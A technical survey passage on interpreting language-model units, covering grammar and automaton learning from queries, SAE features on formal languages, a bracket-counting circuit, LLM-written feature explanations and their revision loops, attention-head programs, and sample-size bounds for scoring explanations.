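In *Learning Context-Free Grammars from Positive Data and Membership Queries*, Kanazawa explains why grammars are harder to learn than automata. Each state of the smallest automaton stands for one of finitely many sets of continuations, and membership queries can test directly whether a string belongs to such a set. A placeholder in a grammar, however, may generate only some of the strings that fit a given context, and a non-regular context-free language has infinitely many different sets of strings that fit a context. Kanazawa's learners assume that each placeholder's strings can be described by combining a few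 contexts, for example as the strings that fit two particular contexts.

Kanazawa's learners use a stream of positive examples instead of equivalence queries, as does the learner for the larger class of languages in *Using Contextual Representations to Efficiently Learn Context-Free Languages* (Clark, Eyraud and Habrard, 2010). An interpretability researcher has something close to this setup, with a corpus to supply the examples and the model to answer membership queries. However, the learners are only guaranteed to converge in the limit, and only if the corpus includes enough of the language.

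### When two grammars can be compared

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they generate the same language, so even a researcher with an exact grammar for a unit could not always check whether a simpler grammar is equivalent to it. Equivalence is decidable for some narrower classes, and Kanazawa and Kappé (2019), in *Decision problems for Clark-congruential languages*, proved this for Clark-congruential grammars.

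A program can also decide whether two visibly pushdown automata accept the same texts. In these automata, the type of each token determines what happens to the stack. Opening tokens add a symbol, closing tokens remove one, and all others leave the stack unchanged. Two such automata therefore have stacks of the same height when they read the same text, so a single pushdown automaton can run both and accept exactly the texts on which they disagree. The two are equivalent if this combined automaton accepts no text, which a program can check.

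Real tokens fit this scheme imperfectly. In Python, a bracket inside a quoted string or a comment doesn't start a new level of nesting, although its token is the same as that of a bracket that does. Some vocabularies also have a single token for two closing brackets, which a researcher would have to split in two.

### Extracting grammars from trained networks

In 2021 Barbot and colleagues published VPL*, a method that extracts visibly pushdown grammars from recurrent networks. As da Silva and Yovine describe it, VPL* converts each well-matched string into a tree. Each opening bracket becomes a node with two branches, one for the text inside the brackets and one for the matching closing bracket and everything after it. A version of L* for trees then learns a tree automaton, which VPL* converts into a grammar. The method looks for counterexamples by using random strings and by searching the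 network's hidden states.

VPL* answers "no" for any tree that does not encode a well-matched string, without querying the network. Every text on which the open-bracket unit fires has an unclosed bracket, so VPL* would wrongly infer that the unit never fires.

Da Silva and Yovine's method, from November 2026, tests random trees instead of searching hidden states. If the tolerated error rate and the chance of failure are both 0.5%, Angluin's formula gives 1,199 trees for the first check. They also added a version that runs the network on ill-matched strings and records those it accepts. One accepted ill-matched string proves that the network's language is not visibly pushdown by their definition, which allows only well-matched strings.

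They first tested 15 visibly pushdown languages, whose tree automata had one to four states. Both versions gave grammars that agreed on every well-matched string in a sample, and the targets correctly rejected all 24,228 ill-matched strings, which made up 79% of the queries. VPL* automatically marks ill-matched strings "no", so the error rate can be low over random trees but higher on well-matched text.

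The results were very different for a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets of one type:

| | VPL* with random trees | Version that also queries ill-matched strings |
|---|---|---|
| States in the tree automaton | 2 | 53 |
| Membership queries | 136 | 13,594 |
| Ill-matched strings tested | 78 | 12,001 |
| Ill-matched strings the network accepted | 33 | 9,535 |

The first version returned exactly the grammar of balanced brackets, but the transformer accepted 79% of the ill-matched strings in the larger test. It accepted strings with too many opening brackets about as often as strings with too many closing ones. A network that accepted every string would have produced the same grammar. The test strings came from the learner's own queries, so the 79% does not estimate the network's general error rate.

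This transformer had access to the whole string at once, whereas most interpretability work is on left-to-right models. A left-to-right counterpart rejected every non-empty string in the sample, so it provided no test of whether such models track nesting.

### Features in models trained on known grammars

When researchers generate the training data from a grammar, they know which quantities a model ought to track. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on three grammars: brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator first, and a small fragment of English. Over 99% of the strings each model generated were valid. They then trained SAEs on the output of the first layer and looked for features that matched parts of the grammar.

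| Grammar | What the feature responds to | Correlation with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 11 or more open brackets | 0.924 |
| Brackets | No open brackets of the first type | 0.925 |
| Brackets | No open brackets of the second type | 0.814 |
| Arithmetic | Exactly one expression still missing | 0.972 |
| English | Adjectives | 0.985 |

Another feature's activation on an opening bracket determined its activation on the matching closing bracket. These features suggest that the models keep some kind of count. But when Menon and colleagues forced the arithmetic feature to a high value, a low value or zero, the model still completed each test sequence with the correct number of expressions. Forcing the adjective feature had almost no visible effect. The researchers did not report this test for the bracket features, so it is unknown whether the model uses them.

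The SAEs also lost information about brackets. Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and had it generate bracket strings. With the best training settings, at most about 50% of the strings were valid on average, and with most other settings almost none were. A modified training objective produced adjective, verb and adverb features that affected the output as predicted, but no such features for brackets or arithmetic. Menon and colleagues suggest that the objective favours features that act without attention, whereas the bracket and arithmetic grammars both rely on attention.

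The SAE features a researcher tries to explain also depend partly on the SAE's design. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared several SAE designs on the same English grammar. In all but one, some features were active together across different parts of speech.

### A circuit that measures the share of brackets

A high correlation with depth does not show that a unit computes depth, because other quantities may rise and fall with it in ordinary text. The weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues provide a case where the computation is visible. The task was to close a Python list with "]" if it was flat and with "]]" if it was nested. The circuit has three stages:

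1. The token "[" turns on a detector.
2. An attention head gives almost equal weight to every token so far and averages the detector over them. This average is the depth signal.
3. A second head compares the signal with a fixed level. Above that level, the model predicts "]]".

The signal is therefore roughly the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give the same signal as four among 20, and two among 40 give a weaker signal than one among 10. In short lists of similar length, the share indicates depth well, so "depth of list nesting" would be a natural explanation for someone who saw only such examples.

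Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two failures, and both occurred. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list as if it were nested. Making a nested list very long caused the model to close it with a single bracket, as if it were flat. The second failure also occurred in ordinary dense models of similar ability.

If the signal is exactly this share, the set of texts that make the unit fire is still context-free for any fixed fractional threshold, because a pushdown automaton can keep a running balance between opening brackets and other tokens. But the set is not visibly pushdown under the usual division of tokens, because ordinary words lower the share and a visibly pushdown automaton leaves its stack unchanged when it reads them. A learner that assumes this division would miss the rule, however many queries it made.

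Averaging does not always cause this problem. Suppose a head averages over the tokens so far, counting each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. After n tokens with d brackets open, and no stray closing ones, the average is d/n. This is above zero exactly when a bracket is open, so in a window of N tokens, a threshold of 1/N reproduces the open-bracket unit without error. Telling depth one from depth two is harder because the right threshold changes with the length of the text.

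The evidence for the shortcut comes from one small model and a circuit that the researchers chose partly because it looked simple. They say they are "reasonably confident" in their account, which leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons in other layers. The dense models' mistakes on long lists are consistent with the same averaging mechanism, but other mechanisms that weaken with length could also cause them.

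## Explanations written and revised by language models

The algorithms that learn automata and grammars need a known class of languages, and most also need a kind of teacher that isn't available for real networks. Interpretability researchers usually rely on a less formal method, in which a language model writes an explanation, invents texts to test it, looks at how the unit responds, and revises the explanation. Each test text is a membership query, and the search for texts on which the explanation fails replaces an equivalence query. No theorem guarantees that this method works, so the reasons to trust it are experimental results and how closely it resembles algorithms that have been proven to work.

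### From a single revision to a loop

In its 2023 study of GPT-2 XL, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain a neuron and then propose possible counterexamples to its explanation. The researchers measured the neuron's activation on those texts, and GPT-4 used the results to revise the explanation. The revisions raised the explanations' scores, though OpenAI also found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

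GPT-4 had to come up with cases where its own explanation might fail. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for negative evidence more systematically, using sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the feature that fires on "Tom" only after "Hello", "Dear Tom" is one such close negative. They divide each explanation into separate components, which suits features with several meanings, and the explainer refines it step by step in a tree. They report that the component format and the tree refinement both improve explanations, and that scoring against close negatives exposes biases in existing methods. *NeuronScope* (2026) also splits a neuron's behaviour into components. Its first draft includes every plausible cue in the top examples, and it then searches for the explanation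 of each component that best predicts activation on held-out data.

In November 2025, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) published *SAGE*, which tests several hypotheses about the same SAE feature in parallel. GPT-5 plays every role in it:

1. It reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and writes four hypotheses.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right.
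3. The system runs the text through the model and records the activation.
4. GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis if the activation is strong and refines it if the match is partial. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, GPT-5 keeps it for the time being and writes a different test. It rejects a hypothesis only after repeated failures.

At the end, GPT-5 combines the accepted hypotheses into one description. Neuronpedia describes one feature in Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't", but the feature did not respond when GPT-5 tested "won't" and "don't". The final description covers only "can't".

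Han and colleagues compared the results with Neuronpedia's explanations for ten random features in each of four layers of three models. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same top examples. Generative accuracy measures whether new texts written from an explanation activate the feature, and predictive accuracy measures how well the explanation predicts activations on held-out texts. Averaged over the four layers, the scores were:

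| Model | Generative, Neuronpedia | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, Neuronpedia | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The loop improves generative accuracy much more than predictive accuracy. It writes texts from a hypothesis and keeps the hypothesis if they activate the feature, which is close to the definition of generative accuracy. An explanation can do well on any test that relies on generated texts and still be too narrow. The smaller gains in predictive accuracy are better evidence that the explanations describe the features more fully.

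In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026), an agent tests a hypothesis about a feature by writing 12 texts on which the feature should fire and 12 matched controls on which it should not. The agent scores every hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and a language model's judgement of coherence, and orders the hypotheses by their average rank across the measures. It then revises them where they scored worst. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the top hypothesis stays the same and no new counterexamples turn up. If hypotheses with different meanings score about equally well, the agent reports them all and flags the feature as having several meanings.

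For one feature in the first layer, the original explanation was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". All four revisions added that the text is informal French, and all ranked above the original. The second revision ranked first and the fourth ranked third, so the explanations did not improve with every revision.

Across many features, a revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the original competed against up to four revisions, and if five hypotheses were equally good and randomly ordered, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The measures used for ranking also guided the revisions. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando note that the improvement tends to appear in the first one or two rounds, which would favour revision somewhat, but the win rates alone are not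 enough to conclude that a typical revision beats a typical first attempt.

### Features that appear to track reasoning

Researchers can use the same tools to challenge an explanation they already find convincing. Several groups have reported SAE features that track a model's reasoning, which they found by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to phrases that often accompany it.

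They begin with a mathematical reason to suspect the phrases. In their model, the activation vector on reasoning text is

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait". The random vector g has an expected squared length of 1 and represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It spreads over k − 1 other directions, at right angles to v₁ and to each other. A sparse code z minimises ‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the columns of W are the k directions. The solution moves each coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2 and sets any coordinate with magnitude below λ/2 to zero.

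The cue has a single large coordinate, so most of it survives. Each coordinate of the varying part has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1), and with many directions nearly all of them vanish. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length of what remains is at most

b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and 100 varying directions, the code keeps 56% of the cue's squared length and at most 1.4% of the rest. The model assumes the SAE already has the right directions, so it describes a possible mechanism and does not predict what training produces.

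The experiments covered 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts. The researchers took 1,000 texts from the reasoning collection and 1,000 from general web text, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each piece. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the averages for reasoning text and web text divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100 in each configuration as candidates.

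They then inserted a few of a candidate's most activating tokens into ordinary text. Some versions put three tokens at the start, scattered them or used them to replace random words. Others inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or tokens with their usual preceding context. A candidate's classification depends on the strongest effect among all these strategies. Across configurations, between 45% and 90% of candidates showed at least a small, statistically significant rise. For the three main models, which account for 14 of the configurations and 1,400 classifications, the shares were:

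| Largest rise after inserting tokens | Share of classifications |
|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

The small effects are weaker evidence than the large ones that a few tokens can drive a supposed reasoning feature. If activations followed bell curves, the distributions with and without the inserted tokens would overlap by 92% at a d of 0.2. Taking the strongest of several strategies also makes a small effect easier to find. And d measures a shift in the average, not whether any particular text crossed a firing threshold. Between 23% and 66% of candidates in these 14 configurations showed large effects.

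Token insertion cannot explain the remaining candidates, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute them, using up to 20 from each configuration. Gemini read the most activating tokens and passages and guessed what pattern the feature detects. It then wrote two kinds of test:

- Texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. These counted as successful if the feature reached more than half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts.
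- Paraphrases of the most activating reasoning passages, with the same meaning in different words. These counted as successful if the feature stayed below 5% of that highest activation.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three successes of each kind. It classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features and rejected 236 of them with high confidence. Many of the features activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others on formal phrases such as "We are given".

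A single success of either kind refutes the claim that the feature fires on exactly the texts that contain reasoning. But the search was designed to find failures, so the result doesn't measure how often the claim fails on ordinary text. Many features with uncontroversial explanations might also fail under the same search, since about half of the descriptions that Dugan and colleagues checked were too broad. The more of these features that fail, the less the result shows about reasoning in particular. Gemini also made the final classifications, and the researchers required a genuine feature to remain stable under any paraphrase that preserves the reasoning, which is a strict standard for a single feature.

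Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top features in Gemma-3-12B. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract describes the changes in this experiment as minimal, although two of the drops are large. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected this way and note that a model might spread information about reasoning over many features.

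### Programs that replace attention heads

A reader has to decide which texts an explanation in English covers, whereas a program can be run without that judgment and substituted for the component it describes. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) did this for attention heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. A head produces a table of weights that determine how much each token draws on every other token available to it. These weights depend on the text, so a researcher can write a program to try to predict them.

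The researchers ran simple children's stories through four models and gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest 2.5% of each head's weights. Claude wrote a Python program that takes the text and outputs the whole table A′. The researchers compared this with the true table A by dividing the overlap by the union:

IoU = Σ min(A, A′) / Σ max(A, A′)

Claude then saw examples on which the program did best and worst, and revised it once. The version that did better on held-out stories went into a library of 1,664 programs, one for each head. The library cost about $150.

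A search of the library then found the program that best matched each head, even if it had been written for another head. The average IoU was 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. BERT, which reads text in both directions, was harder to match.

Part of this success comes from heads with very simple behaviour, such as the many that put most of their weight on the first token. Suppose a head puts 80% of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest over other tokens. A program that always puts 100% on the first token has an overlap of 0.8 and a union of 1.2, so it scores 67% without describing anything else the head does.

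Replacing heads in the running model is a harder test. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, starting with the best-matched heads, and measured perplexity, which rises when a model gives lower probabilities to the tokens that come next. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 14%. With programs from the wrong category, perplexity rose by over 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced.

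They also set the heads' contributions to zero to check whether the heads mattered. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this did more damage than replacing the heads with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were affected, so most of the early replacements show only that the model works without those heads. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, replacing 30% to 40% of heads with programs caused no significant loss. But zeroing heads did almost as well until it reached about half of them in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama, and the programs were clearly better only beyond those points.

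### Language models as rule learners

All of these methods assume that a language model can infer a rule from examples. Real units are a poor test of that assumption because nobody knows the right explanation for them. *FIND* (2023), a benchmark for methods that describe functions, starts from this problem. Bills and colleagues had dealt with it on a small scale by inventing "neuron puzzles", artificial activation patterns with a known rule behind them.

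Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, used 19 of these puzzles. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote three explanations for each puzzle in each of five prompt formats, and a separate model measured how similar each explanation was to the true rule. On a scale where 1 means identical, GPT-3.5's average score ranged from 0.841 to 0.851 across the formats, and GPT-4's from 0.856 to 0.866.

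The similarity scores make it hard to tell how many rules either model found. For randomly chosen real neurons, GPT-3.5's explanations had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.85 to OpenAI's published explanations, most of which score poorly as explanations. A vague resemblance can therefore score almost as high as a correct answer. Similar wording can also describe different sets, as with "2000" and "years 2000 and 2001".

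Lee and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 explained neurons better when its prompt contained just the text and a list of the most active tokens, rather than OpenAI's full list of activation values. Its average simulation score on real neurons rose from 0.172 to 0.212, and the prompt was less than half as long. For GPT-4, the format made no significant difference. Neither model seems to have benefited from the exact values, although an explainer that used every value would have done worse without them.

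People may also overrate explanations. Five of the researchers rated GPT-4's explanations for neurons that OpenAI had already explained fairly well, and their average ratings were between 4.3 and 4.4 out of 5. But GPT-4's explanations for neurons chosen in the same way had simulation scores of about 0.22. Those scores may be low partly because the simulator was weak.

The library of attention programs provides another test, using Claude, a newer model. If Claude had inferred each head's rule from its data, the program it wrote for a head should usually have been the best one in the library for that head. Another program was better for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's. Choosing from the library raised the average IoU by 0.15 in GPT-2 and by 0.39 in TinyLlama, which implies that the programs Claude wrote for these heads averaged only about 0.54 and 0.35. Some of the differences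 may be tiny, since many programs do nearly the same thing, but the averages show that writing programs and then searching among them worked much better than writing one program per head and revising it.

The newest evidence concerns the reverse problem, finding a feature that matches a given concept. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had agents search 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT for the best match to each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text. The agents could write as many test texts as they liked, in batches of up to 64. The researchers then compared each agent's choice with a feature selected by experts.

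The best agent scored 92.9 at separating texts about the concept from confusable ones, such as English texts about Portuguese, while the expert features scored 98.9. The score is 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), so the best agent's features ranked a random matching text above a random non-matching one about 96% of the time. Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall scores, at 65 to 66, compared with 85.6 for the experts. Much of the gap came from how amplifying the chosen feature affected the model's output. Tan and colleagues also found that agents could design texts that ruled out misleading candidates but often misread the activations they measured. An agent that can find a suitable feature for a known concept may not be able to write the rule for an unfamiliar feature, but both tasks require reading activations correctly.

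### What a convergence proof would require

The proofs for learners that use queries and counterexamples depend on three conditions. The learner has a fixed class of hypotheses that includes the target. Each new guess agrees with every answer so far. And if a guess is wrong, the learner eventually receives a counterexample. The revision methods meet these conditions only in part:

| Method | Is the class of hypotheses fixed? | Must a guess fit all earlier answers? | Source of counterexamples |
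|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, GPT-4 writes free English | No | Texts that GPT-4 expects to cause trouble |
| Han and colleagues | No, GPT-5 writes free English | No, a contradicted hypothesis can stay | Mainly texts that a hypothesis says will activate the feature |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | No, the agent writes free English | No, the best average rank wins | 12 predicted positives and 12 controls for each hypothesis |
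| Hayes and colleagues | Yes, once the library is complete | No, the best average match wins | The worst examples in a sample |

A fixed class of sentences would not be enough on its own, because two readers may disagree about which texts a sentence covers. The component format of Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi restricts the shape of an explanation, and semantic regexes restrict it further, but both still contain words that readers have to interpret. The attention programs have a definite meaning, and the complete library contains only 1,664 of them. But the exact rule for a head may not be in the library, and an average match of 69% to 79% suggests that it usually is not.

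The second condition prevents a learner from returning to a guess that a counterexample has eliminated. Without it, an explainer might widen "don't stop" to "stop" after one failure, narrow it again after the next, and repeat this forever. Storing a list of past tests does not prevent this if the explainer can discount them.

SAGE's rule of keeping a contradicted hypothesis for another test makes sense for English explanations, because it is unclear exactly which texts they cover. When GPT-5 writes a text to test a hypothesis about "formal discussions" and the feature doesn't activate, the problem may be the text rather than the hypothesis. The rule would make no sense for an automaton, because a single disagreement is enough to prove it wrong.

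The third condition is the hardest to meet, and the design of the tests determines which errors they can reveal. Testing texts that should activate the feature under a hypothesis can show that the hypothesis is too broad, but not that it is too narrow, because these tests leave out texts that activate the feature but don't fit the hypothesis. Controls can reveal some of these missed activations, but only in texts similar to those the controls are matched to. For the neuron that fires on a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase, controls matched to the English phrase would probably not include any Dutch.

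A corpus is a better source for this kind of error, because each firing in it that an explanation does not cover is a counterexample. If the surrogate is a program, a computer can check it against the label of every prefix in the corpus with almost no computation, and can reject any revision that contradicts an earlier answer. An explainer that wrote programs for single units in this way would meet the second condition exactly, but its surrogates for units that respond to a topic would be longer and less readable. Generated texts would still be needed for combinations that the corpus lacks, such as "Tom" without "Hello".

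### The value of a good prior

A defender of these methods can reply that worst-case guarantees are the wrong standard. Gold's enumeration is slow only because the right candidate may come very late in the list. A language model in effect orders the candidates by how natural they are to people. If most units respond to concepts that people have words for, the right explanation comes early and a few tests are usually enough, even if an adversary could construct stranger units that would need many more.

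Paulo and Belrose (2026) provide the best support for this reply in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. The researchers themselves looked at five short excerpts, four that activate an SAE feature and one that does not, and picked the odd one out without anyone writing a rule. They were right 64% of the time over 105 features, where guessing would give 20%, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Gold's theorem gives no reason to expect four positive examples to be so informative, so people and language models must share expectations that fit many features.

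However, people can do this task without knowing exactly which texts activate a feature. The odd excerpt came from texts that activate other features, so it usually differed in subject. A person who believed that the "can't" feature covers all negative contractions would still pick it out in most cases. Scores were above 80% for a third of the features and below 30%, close to guessing, for one in seven.

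A strong prior can also make a wrong explanation more persuasive. "Reasoning" is a natural concept and fits the texts that activate the supposed reasoning features, but many of those features respond to a few tokens or a stock opening. "Technology and troubleshooting" was a sensible first guess for a feature that turned out to require informal French. In both cases, testing led to a better explanation because the true pattern was easy to name once someone looked for it.

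OpenAI warned in 2023 that neurons might represent concepts that people do not understand or have no words for. The bracket signal that Gao and colleagues traced is a mild example. It tracks the share of opening brackets, but a language model explaining it would probably propose nesting depth long before that.

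## Approximately correct explanations and their sample sizes

A revised explanation may predict most of a unit's firings without matching its firing set exactly, which is enough for many purposes. A weaker goal than an exact match is an explanation that is right on most texts from a stated distribution. Angluin's random tests check whether a single explanation meets this goal. A researcher who picks the best of many candidates needs more data, because with enough candidates, some will fit a sample by luck.

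### Neuron identification as learning in reverse

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) calculates how many examples an approximately correct explanation needs. It treats explaining a neuron as roughly the reverse of training a network. Training searches for a network that reproduces fixed labels, while explanation searches for a label, such as "cat", that matches a fixed neuron. The theory used to bound overfitting in training therefore also applies to explanation.

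Let C be a finite set of candidate explanations, each of which covers a definite set of texts. The accuracy of a candidate is the share of texts on which it agrees with the unit about whether the unit fires. A researcher estimates it from n random texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates for all the candidates are within r of their true values, where

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error above r to 2e^(−2nr²). The chance that at least one of the |C| candidates has such an error is therefore at most 2|C|e^(−2nr²), and setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula. If no error exceeds r, the candidate with the best estimate is at most 2r less accurate than the best candidate in C, since its estimate may be up to r too high and the best candidate's up to r too low.

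With 10,000 candidates, 10,000 texts and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.025. r grows slowly with the number of candidates. For example, it rises only from 0.023 to 0.026 when the list of candidates changes from 1,198 concepts to 20,000 English words, both of which Yan and colleagues used.

The required sample size is manageable even when an explanation can be any short English sentence. GPT-2's vocabulary allows 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, sentences of 20 tokens, most of them gibberish. If all of them are candidates, r is about 0.105, and about 170,000 texts bring it back to 0.025. Each sentence must cover a definite set of texts. A scorer model can determine that set if it always gives the same answer to the same question, but the guarantee then applies to the scorer's interpretation of the sentence.

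Automata over the full vocabulary are a far larger class. An automaton with three states has 150,771 transitions, and each can lead to any of the three states, so an r of 0.025 requires about 133 million texts. If the researcher sorts the vocabulary into ten groups in advance, about 31,000 texts are enough.

Yan and colleagues simulated a neuron with 1,000 artificial candidate concepts and found that the error shrank in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem predicts. Their experiments on real networks all used image models, so they do not show how well the method works for units in language models.

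### Units that fire rarely

For a unit that fires on one text in a thousand, the explanation "never fires" is 99.9% accurate. A perfect explanation is only 0.001 more accurate, so a bound of 0.025 is too loose to distinguish them. Ten million independent texts would reduce r to 0.0008 for 10,000 candidates, but the chosen candidate could still be 0.0016 less accurate than the best, which is more than the 0.001 difference between these two explanations.

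Precision, recall and IoU are calculated only from texts that the explanation covers or on which the unit fires. (Yan and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall".) IoU is the number of texts that meet both conditions divided by the number that meet at least one. AUROC is the probability that the unit's activation is higher on a random covered text than on a random uncovered one.

The bounds for these scores have the same form as the bound for accuracy, but with fewer texts in place of n. Suppose the unit fires on one text in a thousand and each candidate covers one in a thousand. With 10,000 texts, 10,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

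| Score | Texts that count | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All 10,000 | 0.025 |
| Precision | About 10 that the explanation covers | 0.80 |
| Recall | About 10 on which the unit fires | 0.80 |
| IoU | Between 10 and 20 that meet either condition | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| AUROC | In effect about 10 | 0.80 |

All these scores run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 0.80 is almost useless. Reducing the bound on recall to 0.025 takes about 10,000 firings, or ten million texts.

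Yan and colleagues also simulated a rare concept, present in one image in a thousand, with a neuron that fires on 5% of images. Estimates of precision and AUROC were much less reliable than estimates of recall and IoU. Recall could be estimated well because the neuron fired often. SAE features usually fire far less often, so their recall would also be hard to estimate.

A much smaller sample is enough if some candidate fits every label. By the same reasoning as for Angluin's random tests, with

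n = ln(|C|/δ) / ε

texts, the chance that any candidate with an error rate of ε or more survives every test is at most δ. If ε is 0.0001, a tenth of the unit's firing rate, this takes about 122,000 texts for 10,000 candidates and 2.2 million for all 20-token sentences. Any surviving explanation then has precision and recall of about 90% or more. But a researcher who describes a unit in ordinary English will often find exceptions to every candidate, and then this faster rate does not apply.

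### Scores that detect both kinds of error

A common remedy is to test an explanation on equal numbers of texts where the unit fires and texts where it doesn't. The explanation "never fires" then scores only 50%. But this balance makes it hard to see when an explanation is too broad. Suppose a unit fires on 0.1% of texts, and an explanation covers all of those texts and 1% of the rest. The explanation scores 99.5% on average in a balanced test, but the unit fires on only 9% of the texts the explanation covers in the corpus.

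EleutherAI acknowledged this problem in 2024, writing that randomly sampled counterexamples are a weak signal for precision. If an explanation matches one silent text for every text that activates the neuron, half of its predicted activations are wrong. A random sample of 50 silent texts would still include none of these wrongly matched texts 95% of the time. A researcher would need about 3,000 silent texts for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

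*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* uses two checks to find which scores detect such errors. Both start with the correct labels for a neuron. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random false ones until the number of positive labels doubles, as if the explanation were too broad. A score passes if it falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in each test.

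The effect of these changes on a perfect explanation is easy to calculate. For a unit that fires on one text in a thousand, the scores become:

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

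Five of the 18 scores in the study passed both the missing labels test and the extra labels test: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% of real neurons in the missing labels test, and balanced accuracy for only 54% in the extra labels test, while correlation fell for over 99% in both. Most failures occurred because the neurons rarely fired. For simulated neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall passed the extra labels test.

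How the researcher samples the texts also matters. Correlation passed on random texts but failed when half of the texts were those that activated the neuron most strongly, as in OpenAI's 2023 method. The study then measured how well each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, using neurons whose correct explanations were known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and recall 0.67. Correlation reached only 0.66 when top-activating and random texts were mixed.

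Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement and does not reduce the amount of data needed. F1 and IoU depend on the same rare texts as precision and recall. Accuracy has the tightest bound but is the least informative score for a rare unit.

The main work in using a large sample is deciding which texts an explanation covers, especially if a language model has to read them all. The uneven sampling that Oikarinen and colleagues used with crowd workers reduces this work.

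### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An explanation that predicts firing well may describe a unit that plays little part in the model's computation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stayed random or nearly random. GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each SAE from their top examples, then used each description to try to tell 50 texts on which the feature fired from 50 on which it did not. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90, and a version whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.87 (0.88 in one passage of the paper).

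This version was far from random. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so training could account for up to 36% of each direction's squared length. Training also shaped the encoder, which determines when a feature fires, without this restriction. When the encoder's weights stayed random, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

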